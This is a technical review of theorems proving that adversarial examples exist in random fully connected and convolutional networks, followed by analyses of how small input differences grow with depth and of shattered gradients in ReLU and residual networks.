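Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient of the output stays above a fixed length everywhere near a typical input. Following the gradient downhill therefore keeps lowering the output until its sign changes, after a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier theorems derived adversarial examples from the distribution of the inputs, so they applied to any classifier. Because this proof relies on properties of the network instead, it also covers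 tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly.

They added a small test on trained networks with 2 to 8 layers, which had learned to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. That distance is the right order of magnitude, but it is roughly a tenth of the image's length.

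Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that two-layer networks don't need shrinking layers for the attack to work, and that one straight step along the gradient is enough. Under the scaling above, the output and the length of its gradient are both about 1. For smooth activation functions, the gradient changes by at most about 1/√d per unit of distance, again apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by only about 1%.

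The function is this close to linear because each hidden unit bends it only along that unit's own weight vector, and in a space of many dimensions a given direction is almost perpendicular to most of those vectors. The positive and negative bends also largely cancel. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis, but they note that the function may be very complicated over distances comparable to the length of the image vector.

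They tested this on random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step changed the sign for all 10,000 combinations of network and input. The step size needed stayed about the same as the networks grew. Deeper networks behaved the same way but needed more inputs and units to reach a 100% success rate.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They isolated the property that makes a single step work:

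‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖ is much smaller than ‖∇f(x)‖ for every v no longer than about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output f at x, and |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is the distance from x to the nearest point where f would change sign if it were exactly linear. The condition requires the gradient to stay nearly constant over that distance. A ReLU network isn't smooth in the usual sense, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But a short move switches only a small share of the units, and together these jumps change the gradient only slightly.

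Finally, Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the remaining limits on width and allowed almost any continuous activation function. They could do so because they only required the network's output to be close to linear along the line that the attacker follows, even if it bends in other directions.

### Convolutional networks and rotations

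A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position, so the entries of its weight matrix are far from independent, and the proofs above don't carry over directly. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that a similar result holds for convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved a version of this conjecture with a different argument, based on rotations.

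In this theorem, the input has n positions with d channel values each, so d is the number of channels at one position rather than the total number of inputs. The channel values at a position form a vector in d-dimensional space, and the set of all rotations of that space is called SO(d). We can transform an image by applying the same rotation to the vector at every position.

The first layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the image before drawing them doesn't change the probabilities. Daniely can therefore ask whether a randomly rotated copy of the image has an adversarial example in a fixed network, instead of whether a fixed image has one in a random network.

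The rotated copies fall into two groups, those with a positive output and those with a negative output. An odd activation function, such as tanh, reverses the sign of its output when the sign of its input is reversed. If all the activation functions are odd, reversing the sign of the whole image reverses the sign of the network's output. When d is even, this reversal is itself a rotation, so each copy with a positive output can be paired with one with a negative output, and the two groups are equally large.

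The last ingredient is an isoperimetric inequality. The classical one states that a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. In many dimensions, inequalities of this kind imply that nearly all points lie close to any set that contains a fair share of them. For rotated copies, if a set contains a fraction p of them, the fraction lying further than r from the set is at most

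exp(−(d − 2)r²p² / 8L²).

L is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the n channel vectors, and it limits how far a rotation can move the image. We apply the inequality separately to the positive and negative copies, with p = ½ and r = τL/√(d − 2), where we can choose τ. The probability that a random copy is further than r from at least one of the two groups is at most 2exp(−τ²/32). Otherwise, the copy is within r of both groups, so it is within r of an image of the opposite class.

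This argument requires only the first layer to be convolutional and random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as their activations are odd and their weights are independent of the first layer's. The argument shows that an adversarial example exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

The guarantee is also of little use for ordinary photos. A probability of 90% requires a τ of about 9.8. With 1,024 channels at each of 49 positions, r is then at most 31% of the length of the input, and about 5% for an input that looks random. A color photo has only three channels, an odd number, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even with four channels, r would be more than three times the length of the image.

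ReLU is not an odd function, so a random ReLU network might give nearly all rotated copies the same sign. Daniely shows that this is unlikely if the depth is fixed and there are enough channels. He takes a small random sample of copies and shows that their features stay a minimum distance apart through all the layers. The random weights of the last layer then almost certainly make some of the outputs positive and others negative. The ReLU result is slightly weaker and requires every layer to be random.

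### Convolutional networks and a single gradient step

Daniely and Mehalel proved that in a random convolutional network, one gradient step from an image x produces an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the total number of input values. This distance shrinks relative to ‖x‖ as the number of positions grows, even if the number of channels stays the same.

Their network has a fixed number of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer with a single output f. The kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, as if the left edge joined the right and the top joined the bottom. The proof rests on three facts about an input x, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

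1. The output f(x) is between −a and a.
2. The gradient of f at x has a length of at least C.
3. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

Suppose that f(x) is positive. By the second and third facts, the gradient has a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout the ball of radius 2a/C around x. Follow the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C. The output falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance, so over the whole path it falls by at least

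(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

It started at a or less, so it ends at −a/3 or less, and the sign has changed.

With a = 1 and C = 0.5, for example, the path has length 4. The gradient's length never drops below 1/3, so the output falls by at least 4/3, from at most 1 to at most −1/3. If the function were exactly linear, a path of length 2 would bring the output to zero. The extra length compensates for any shrinking of the gradient along the way.

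A single straight step works for the same reason. Along the step, the gradient changes by at most a third of its original length, so the output keeps falling at no less than two thirds of its initial rate. A step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖, which is at most 2a/C, again lowers the output by at least 4a/3.

The first fact is the easiest to show. If the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, the mean square of the features doesn't grow from layer to layer, and neither does the output's. The output then has at most a 1% chance of being larger than 10, so we can set a = 10.

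To show the second fact, Daniely and Mehalel follow an arbitrary direction through the layers. Every channel in a layer has a reasonable chance of responding to that direction, so when there are many channels, it is very unlikely that nearly all of them fail to respond. Each layer therefore shrinks the direction by at most a fixed factor, and so does any fixed number of layers combined, though the combined factor may be larger.

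The third fact depends on the number of positions. The final layer spreads its weight over all of them, so the output depends only very slightly on any single feature, and less as the number of positions grows. A perturbation of fixed length can change the slopes of the activation functions only by a limited total amount, because the convolutions' bounded singular values limit how much they can stretch it. The change in the gradient is at most a constant times the product of this total amount and the output's dependence on a single feature, so it goes to zero as the number of positions grows.

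These results hold with a probability of at least 95%, but the constants are far too loose for the bound to be informative about a network of practical size. For a network with five layers and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, shifted to pass through zero, C in the proof is about 0.0000004. That makes 2a/C about 47 million, while a photo with 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem concerns images that get larger while the network's depth stays the same, so that the length of the image grows but the bound on the distance stays fixed.

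### What each theorem assumes

These theorems all require random weights in every layer, except in the odd-activation case, where only the first layer has to be random. Their other conditions differ.

| Theorem | Layers | Activation | Depth | Width | How to find the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
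| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected | Smooth or ReLU | Two layers | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | Fixed | No layer exponentially wider than another | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Almost any continuous function | Fixed | Any, as long as it grows with d | One gradient step |
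| Daniely, odd activations | First layer convolutional, the rest arbitrary | Odd, such as tanh | Any | Any | No method given |
| Daniely, ReLU | Convolutional | ReLU | Fixed | Many more channels than the logarithm of the input size | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, then one fully connected | Smooth, with a slope that doesn't vanish on both sides of zero | Fixed | Channels can't increase much between layers, or outnumber positions | One gradient step |

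The last row excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. It also excludes tanh, which flattens out on both sides.

The conditions on channels are a more serious limitation. The theorem requires the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a five-layer network on a 224×224 grid, one step of the proof would need about 3,500 channels per layer to bring the probability of failure down to around 1%, but a color photo has only three. The number of positions must also stay the same throughout the network, which rules out striding and pooling. In the last layers of a ResNet, the channels far outnumber the positions.

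The depth must also be fixed. Bartlett and colleagues show that an extremely deep and wide random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input of a given length, so the output's sign never changes and the network has no adversarial examples. Their proof requires at least d³ layers, about 480 million for an MNIST digit, so it doesn't directly apply to networks people build.

### Nearly linear is the opposite of erratic

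In the proofs that use a single gradient step, the output changes sign because the function is nearly linear over the length of the perturbation. Half the perturbation has about half the effect, and the gradient at the original image is enough to predict the output at the altered one. In a chaotic system, this kind of prediction fails after enough iterations, however small the initial error. If the output of these networks flipped back and forth over distances shorter than the perturbation, a single step along the initial gradient would change the sign only by chance.

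The rotation argument doesn't use the gradient, and it applies equally to a function that changes sign erratically and to one that changes sign along a single smooth boundary. So the existence of adversarial examples close to an input is not evidence for or against a network being erratic. How easily a gradient step finds them is better evidence.

The linear explanation may fit deeper networks less well. Montanari and Wu observe that a random network computes a rougher function as its depth increases. The network will still have adversarial examples if its output is positive for a fair share of inputs and negative for a fair share, but they expect a single gradient step to be less likely to find those examples.

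Of the two main observations about real networks, the theorems explain why a chosen perturbation can do what random noise can't, but not why perturbations made for one network fool another. In two networks with independently drawn random weights, the gradients at a given image are almost perpendicular, so a perturbation made for the first acts on the second like random noise. Bubeck and colleagues note that in their random ReLU networks a single direction works for many different inputs, but that direction comes from the weights of the particular network. A nearly linear account could explain transfer only if different networks ended up with similar weights or gradients, which doesn't happen when the weights are drawn independently at random.

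Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that current image encoders do not, since a change of about one gray level in the most sensitive direction moved the features much less than predicted from the Jacobian.

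## How a difference grows from layer to layer

Most of the theorems about nearly linear networks keep the depth fixed. Each additional layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by another factor. A factor of 1.1 per layer enlarges the difference 117-fold over 50 layers, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.5% of its original size.

### The Jacobian as a product

A layer multiplies the previous layer's features by a weight matrix and adds a constant, called a bias, to each result. These sums are the layer's pre-activations. The activation function then turns them into features. When the input changes slightly, each feature changes by the change in its pre-activation times the slope of the activation function at that point. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the weight matrices, and each D is a diagonal matrix containing one layer's slopes, the Jacobian of L layers is

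J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

The biases don't appear in the product, but they and the input affect it through the slopes. Suppose the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU, and the output adds 2 times the first feature to 5 times the second. At the input (1, 2), the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so the slopes are 1 and 0. The second unit therefore contributes nothing to the Jacobian, which is (2, 2). At (2, 1), both pre-activations are positive, so both slopes are 1 and the Jacobian is (7, −3). With the same weights, the largest stretch has gone from 2.8 to 7.6.

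A layer's matrix stretches some directions more than others, so the layer has no single growth factor. We can measure the most that each layer could stretch a perturbation, or how much it stretches a typical one, and in a deep network these two measures differ enormously.

### Worst-case growth in AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the worst-case stretch of each layer in AlexNet. The last column shows the product of these values up to and including each layer, which is an upper bound on how much a difference can grow by that point.

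| Layer | Largest possible stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

This is too large to guarantee anything useful. It ensures that the class scores move by less than 1 only if the perturbation is shorter than about 0.0000013. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing one color value of one pixel by one gray level is a perturbation of length 0.004, about 3,000 times too long.

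The true bound may be even higher. Szegedy and colleagues treat max pooling as multiplying a difference by at most 1, which is correct if the pooling windows don't overlap. AlexNet's windows do overlap, and one value can be the largest in up to four of them, so each of its three pooling layers could multiply a difference by up to 2.

Szegedy and colleagues stress that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large bound doesn't imply that any exist. They also say the bounds don't explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

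The product of the layers' norms is usually far too high an estimate because the directions that the layers stretch most rarely line up. For example, suppose a network has 50 layers of N units each and no activation functions, where N is much larger than 50. Every weight is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Each weight matrix then has a largest singular value of about 2, so the product of the norms is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But by random-matrix theory, the largest singular value of the product of the matrices is about 12, and a typical perturbation keeps roughly its original length.

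Even so, depth makes the response more uneven. One of these layers stretches a difference twice as much in the worst direction as in a typical one, and for 50 layers the ratio is 12. This is one way an untrained network can respond strongly in directions that random noise mostly misses.

### The singular values of a convolution

For a 56×56 feature map with 64 channels, a convolutional layer's matrix has 200,704 rows and as many columns, or about 40 billion entries. Finding its largest singular value directly would take a lot of computation, but the Fourier transform breaks the problem into thousands of small ones.

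The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies, from uniform brightness to a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it turns each wave into a wave of the same frequency, though it may change the wave's height and shift it sideways. This holds exactly if the kernel wraps around at the image's edges.

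For example, apply the kernel (−1, 1) to a row of four pixels that wraps around:

- The uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, a stretch of 0.
- The slow wave 1, 0, −1, 0 becomes −1, −1, 1, 1, a stretch of √2.
- The alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes −2, 2, −2, 2, a stretch of 2.

A copy of the slow wave shifted by one pixel is also stretched by √2, which brings the total to four singular values for four pixels. This kernel responds most strongly to the finest pattern, while a kernel that averages neighboring pixels, such as (½, ½), responds least to it.

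With several channels, the layer also mixes waves across channels, but only waves of the same frequency. For m input and m output channels, an m×m matrix describes this mixing at each frequency. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves that the singular values of all these small matrices together are exactly those of the layer, and gives two lines of code to compute them. In the example above, that means computing the singular values of 3,136 matrices of size 64×64 instead of one matrix with 40 billion entries.

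In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the layers closest to the input had the largest norms, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. In a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular values of the convolutional layers were between 2.5 and 2.8.

The researchers then retrained the CIFAR-10 network, and every 100 steps they reduced any singular value above a set limit. A limit of 1 lowered the test error from 6.2% to 5.5%, and a limit of 0.5 lowered it to 5.3%. Even with a limit of 0.1, the error was only 6.7%, so the network didn't need large layer norms to classify accurately. It may not have become less sensitive to its input, though, because its normalization layers can scale the features back up after a convolution shrinks them.

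Most convolutional layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) therefore treats the Fourier result as an approximation and adjusts it.

A stride greater than 1 causes a different problem, because the layer skips positions and some waves that differ in the full image then look the same. Szegedy and colleagues combine each group of indistinguishable waves into one larger matrix and take the largest singular value over all these matrices. According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), there is no known practical way to list every singular value of a strided layer. But if the edges wrap around and the stride divides the image size, the larger matrices should also give the full list.

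### Typical growth in wide random networks

Layer norms are of little use for predicting what happens to a typical perturbation. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked this out for random networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They used mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average effect. The method becomes exact as the width of the layers approaches infinity.

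Their network is fully connected, with N units per layer. The weights have mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases have mean 0 and variance σ_b². Each pre-activation is then a sum of many small independent terms, so the pre-activations in a wide layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance q is also the squared length of the pre-activation vector divided by N. If φ is the activation function, z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z, the next layer has variance

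q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

This is the length map. In a network with zero biases and tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, every input shrinks towards zero if σ_w is below 1. If σ_w is above 1, short inputs get longer and long ones get shorter until q settles at a fixed value q*. With nonzero biases, q settles at a nonzero value for any σ_w.

Two inputs also have a correlation c, the cosine of the angle between their pre-activation vectors. Once both lengths have settled, the correlation map gives the next layer's value:

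c′ = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always stays at 1. If c is slightly below 1, the slope of the map at 1 determines whether it moves back towards 1 or further away. That slope is

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

the weight variance times the mean squared slope of the activation function.

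The same formula follows from the Jacobian. A small perturbation to one layer's pre-activations changes each unit in the next layer by a sum of terms, each the product of a weight, a slope and one entry of the perturbation. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the products of different terms average to zero because the weights are independent with mean 0. Summing the remaining squares over all the units gives χ₁ times the squared length of the perturbation.

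So each layer multiplies the squared distance between nearby inputs by χ₁, and the distance by √χ₁. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* therefore gives the Lyapunov exponent as ½ ln χ₁. Farid uses ln χ₁, which is twice as large but has the same sign.

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered when χ₁ is below 1, which makes nearby inputs converge, and chaotic when χ₁ is above 1, which makes them separate. In a chaotic tanh network, the lengths stay bounded while the correlation falls to a value below 1. With very large weights, the features of any two inputs end up nearly perpendicular.

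Tanh networks can amplify differences even though tanh is flat for large inputs. Larger weights push more units into the flat parts of the curve, which reduces the mean squared slope, but they also stretch the differences that get through, and the stretching has the larger effect. With large weights and no biases, χ₁ is roughly half of σ_w.

Simulations with 1,000 units per layer closely matched the theory. Lengths often settled within 4 layers, but correlations typically took about 20, so a network as deep as ResNet-18 would end before two inputs had finished separating or converging. Because a feedforward network stops at a finite depth, Poole and colleagues call its behavior in this regime "transient chaos".

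The average also hides differences between inputs. Storm and colleagues note that the largest exponent is the same for every input only in the limit of infinite width. In a finite network, some inputs can have large positive exponents even if the average over inputs is zero.

### The threshold for ReLU

In a ReLU network, the pre-activations are equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the slopes are 1 and half are 0. The mean squared slope is therefore ½, which gives χ₁ = σ_w²/2 and puts the threshold at σ_w² = 2. He initialization, a common way of choosing a ReLU network's starting weights, uses this value.

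At σ_w² = 2.42, each layer multiplies distances by √1.21 = 1.1, so they grow 117-fold in 50 layers. At σ_w² = 1.62, the factor is 0.9, and distances shrink to 0.005 of their original size in 50 layers.

But ReLU has a length map that is also a straight line:

q′ = (σ_w²/2) q + σ_b².

Without biases, the features' lengths therefore grow at the same rate as the distances. In the first example above, two feature vectors end up 117 times as far apart, but both are also 117 times as long. Doubling every weight in a layer doubles its features but doesn't change the angles between the feature vectors.

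The angles shrink. Two perpendicular inputs have features about 71 degrees apart after one wide random ReLU layer and about 60 degrees apart after two, whatever the weight variance. Very small angles barely change from one layer to the next. A random ReLU network above the threshold is therefore more like the map from x to 1000x than the doubling map. It separates nearby inputs by enlarging everything, and because its features aren't confined to a bounded region, it fails one of the basic conditions for chaos. A tanh network above its threshold meets that condition, although its depth is still finite.

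### Convolutions have the same threshold

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues repeated the analysis for random convolutional networks with many channels. The boundary between order and chaos was the same line as for fully connected networks, χ₁ = 1, even for small images. Using convolutions therefore doesn't make a wide random network any more chaotic.

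Their main calculation compares different positions in one image instead of two different images. In the ordered phase, the features at all positions approach the same values, and in the chaotic phase they become less correlated. Comparing two images gives qualitatively the same behavior.

Convolution makes the growth of a difference depend on its spatial frequency. Each layer averages the statistics of its features over the positions under the kernel, which smooths out variation across the image. In one dimension, a kernel of width 3 with equal weight variances multiplies the size of a variation by 0.80 per layer if the variation repeats every 8 positions. At the threshold, such a variation falls to about a third of its size in 5 layers, while one that repeats every 32 positions takes about 85 layers to fall as far. Only differences that are uniform across the image survive indefinitely.

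Xiao and colleagues suspected that this smoothing harms accuracy in very deep networks. They initialized networks at the threshold with ordinary random orthogonal kernels, which preserve the length of every input. After training, these networks reached 100% training accuracy at nearly every depth, but their test accuracy fell as depth increased. The researchers then initialized each kernel with nonzero weights only at its center, so that the untrained network did not average over neighboring positions. With this change, tanh networks of up to 10,000 layers learned to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without residual connections or normalization.

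At that depth, a factor of 1.01 per layer would enlarge a difference about 10⁴³ times, and a factor of 0.99 would shrink it by about as much, so the network has to start very close to the threshold. Being at the threshold only on average isn't ideal either. Orthogonal matrices have singular values that are all exactly 1, whereas independent random weights with the same average give a wide spread, as in the 50-layer example above. In experiments, orthogonal kernels made training significantly faster.

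### Residual connections

A residual block's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the layers inside it. If the inner Jacobian is random with mean 0, the cross terms cancel on average, so the squared distance between nearby inputs grows on average by a factor greater than 1. A random residual network therefore can't shrink typical small differences, however small its weights.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found that the rate of growth depends on the activation function. In a tanh network, each block adds a bounded amount to the features, so their squared length grows in proportion to depth. The pre-activations grow too, and more and more units reach the flat parts of tanh. At layer l, the additional growth is proportional to 1/√l, and the factors multiply to roughly

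exp(A√L)

after L layers, where A depends on the weights and biases. Quadrupling the depth squares this growth. In an ordinary chaotic network, where growth is exponential in L, quadrupling the depth raises it to the fourth power.

ReLU has no flat part on the positive side, so its mean squared slope stays at ½. If a block's two weight matrices have variances σ_w²/N and σ_v²/N, the squared distance grows by a factor of

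1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2

per block. With both σ values equal to 1, that is 1.5 per block, and distances grow about 25,000-fold over 50 blocks. The features grow at nearly the same rate and the angles between them still shrink, so this is again mostly a change of scale. In one set of simulations with somewhat larger weights, the numbers became too large for the computer after around 100 layers.

Yang and Schoenholz also trained networks on MNIST from many different starting weights. The best starting weights for tanh networks kept gradient growth under control, while the best for ReLU networks drove different inputs as far apart as possible without numerical overflow. Some initial expansion of the differences between inputs can therefore be useful, at least in these fully connected networks.

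### Normalization

Batch normalization takes each unit's pre-activations over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. ResNets usually contain many batch normalization layers. These layers keep features at a steady size, so one might expect them to prevent runaway growth.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in random fully connected networks. This happens with any activation function, and changing the weight variance doesn't prevent it because the normalization cancels the change.

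The ReLU case shows how this happens. For a large batch, normalized pre-activations have variance 1, and ReLU turns them into features with a mean square of ½. A part of this, 1/(2π), is common to the whole batch. The next normalization subtracts that part, which leaves about 0.34, and scales the remainder back up to 1. The differences between images grow along with it. Since the mean squared slope is ½, the squared distance between two nearby inputs grows by a factor of

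½ / (½ − 1/(2π)) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47

per layer. Distances grow by 1.21 per layer, or about 14,000-fold in 50 layers.

In a plain ReLU network, the difference grows through a change of scale. Batch normalization holds the lengths fixed, so the angle between the two inputs has to grow instead. A random ReLU network with batch normalization behaves like a tanh network in its chaotic phase, whatever the weight variance.

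This finding has limits. Yang and colleagues report that a single training step made gradient sizes much more even. Their theory also leaves out residual connections, and they cite earlier work that found batch normalization beneficial in networks that have them. ResNets use batch normalization, residual connections and convolutions, so neither calculation describes them fully.

Other studies associate normalization with stability. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of chaos in language models, cites work by Tomihari and colleagues in which normalization layers kept the largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. That setting differs from plain networks with batch normalization, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

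### Transformers and mixed activations

A transformer represents its input as vectors called tokens, one for each piece of text or patch of an image. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks process each token separately. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) reports an order-to-chaos transition in random transformers too. The tokens collapse onto a line in the ordered phase, while in the chaotic phase they repel one another until they are all equally far apart.

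In a plain fully connected network, nearby inputs start to separate at the same weight scale at which gradients start to grow with depth. In a transformer, these two thresholds differ. Tokens can move apart while gradients vanish, or converge while gradients explode, so there are four phases instead of two. A random transformer may therefore be called chaotic because its tokens separate, but this doesn't show that its output is sensitive to small input changes.

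Cowsik and colleagues defined one exponent for the angles between tokens and another for the gradients. Together, the exponents' values before training were a good predictor of the test loss after training, and the loss was lowest when both exponents were zero.

Most studies move networks across the boundary between order and chaos by changing the weights. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* instead changes the mix of activation functions. Each unit randomly receives either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. When the weights are scaled so that very small signals keep their size, tanh makes the features shrink with depth and Swish makes them grow. For very small inputs, the theory predicts that the two effects cancel when 91% of the units use Swish. In simulations with 500 units per layer, 20 layers and larger inputs, the Lyapunov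 exponent changed sign at about 83%. The theory also predicts a lower percentage for larger inputs, but its simple correction formula gives about 60%.

The study also included networks trained on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing, which had the best test performance near the predicted transition. But these networks had only two hidden layers, and the study's analysis implies that networks this shallow should gain little from being close to the transition. Something else may explain the result.

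### Weights after training

All these growth factors describe networks before training. Yang and Schoenholz were surprised by how well their theory predicted test performance, since it doesn't describe the dynamics of training. The theory can predict success without describing the trained network because the starting weights affect whether a deep network can learn at all.

The calculations assume that the weights are independent of one another. But training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same errors, which can align the direction one layer stretches most with the direction the next layer stretches most. This alignment may barely show up in each layer's average stretch.

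Suppose that each of ten layers has 1,000 units and no activation function, and preserves length in every direction except one, which it stretches threefold. The mean squared stretch is then (999 + 9)/1000, or 1.008 per layer, so the mean field calculation for random networks predicts that the squared length of a perturbation grows by about 8% over ten layers. But if each layer maps its stretched direction onto the next layer's, the length of a perturbation along that direction grows 3¹⁰ times, or about 59,000-fold. The product of the layer norms gives exactly this growth, which the mean field calculation greatly underestimates. Trained networks could lie anywhere between these extremes, so how much they amplify small changes has to be measured directly, as in the work of Kent and of Storm and colleagues.

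## How quickly the gradient changes between nearby inputs

A growth factor describes how steep a network is at one input, but a steep function can be very regular. The map from x to 1000x has a gradient of 1,000 everywhere, so measuring it once is enough to predict the output for any input. A function is rough if its gradient changes quickly, even if its output barely changes. The gradient of 0.01 sin(500x) swings from 5 to −5 within a distance of about 0.006, but no change to the input can move the output by more than 0.02.

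People who call a network chaotic often mean that its gradient changes quickly between nearby inputs. The Jacobian at one image can be used to predict a perturbation's effect even when the features respond steeply, as long as they respond regularly. It is of little use for this when it changes over a distance much shorter than the perturbation.

### Regions with a fixed gradient

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. While every unit keeps its state, each unit's slope in the Jacobian's product stays fixed at 0 or 1, so the network is a linear function plus a constant.

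Take the small network from before, whose hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and whose output adds 2 times the first feature to 5 times the second. The first unit switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second along x₁ = x₂. These lines divide the plane into four regions:

| Active units | Gradient of the output |
|---|---|
| Both | (7, −3) |
| First only | (2, 2) |
| Second only | (5, −5) |
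| Neither | (0, 0) |

Moving from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) crosses the second line. The gradient jumps from (2, 2) to (7, −3), but the output only rises from 4.02 to 4.07. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, even at the borders between regions, where it has kinks.

Depth can create far more regions than width. Two ReLU units can compute the tent map, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying it twice gives two tents. Applying it ten times, which takes ten layers and 20 units, gives 512 tents made of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. A single hidden layer with 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces along a line, because each unit adds at most one kink.

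The tent map is chaotic when repeated forever, and it has the same exponent as the doubling map, ln 2. The ten-layer network stops after ten steps, and its weights are carefully chosen. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. The proof concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show how rough an ordinary network is.

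### Shattered gradients

To measure roughness, Balduzzi and colleagues built random ReLU networks with one input, one output, and 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. They then calculated how the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on the number of grid steps between the inputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that with one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk. Each time the input passes a unit's threshold, the unit switches on and adds its weight to the gradient, so neighboring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient resembled white noise, and even neighboring inputs had nearly unrelated gradients, which they call shattering. In a 50-layer residual network with batch normalization, the gradient resembled something between the two.

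The decay in correlation between the gradients at two inputs can be explained by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and zero otherwise. When the weights are random and independent, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two gradients depends only on the share of paths that are active for both inputs.

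Suppose that half of each layer's units are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two nearby inputs, as would happen if each unit's activity were independent between the inputs. Then only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs. A residual block also has a direct path that is always active. Without normalization, each block doubles the variance of the gradient and multiplies the covariance by 1 + ½, so it multiplies the correlation by ¾ instead of ½.

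| Random network | Correlation after L layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (½)^L | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (¾)^L | 0.06 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Residual, with batch normalization | About 1/(β√L) | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Here β scales what each block adds to its input, and the last row uses β = 1. Batch normalization slows the decay because features grow with depth, and rescaling them makes each later block's contribution relatively smaller. With β = 0.1, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is still 0.7.

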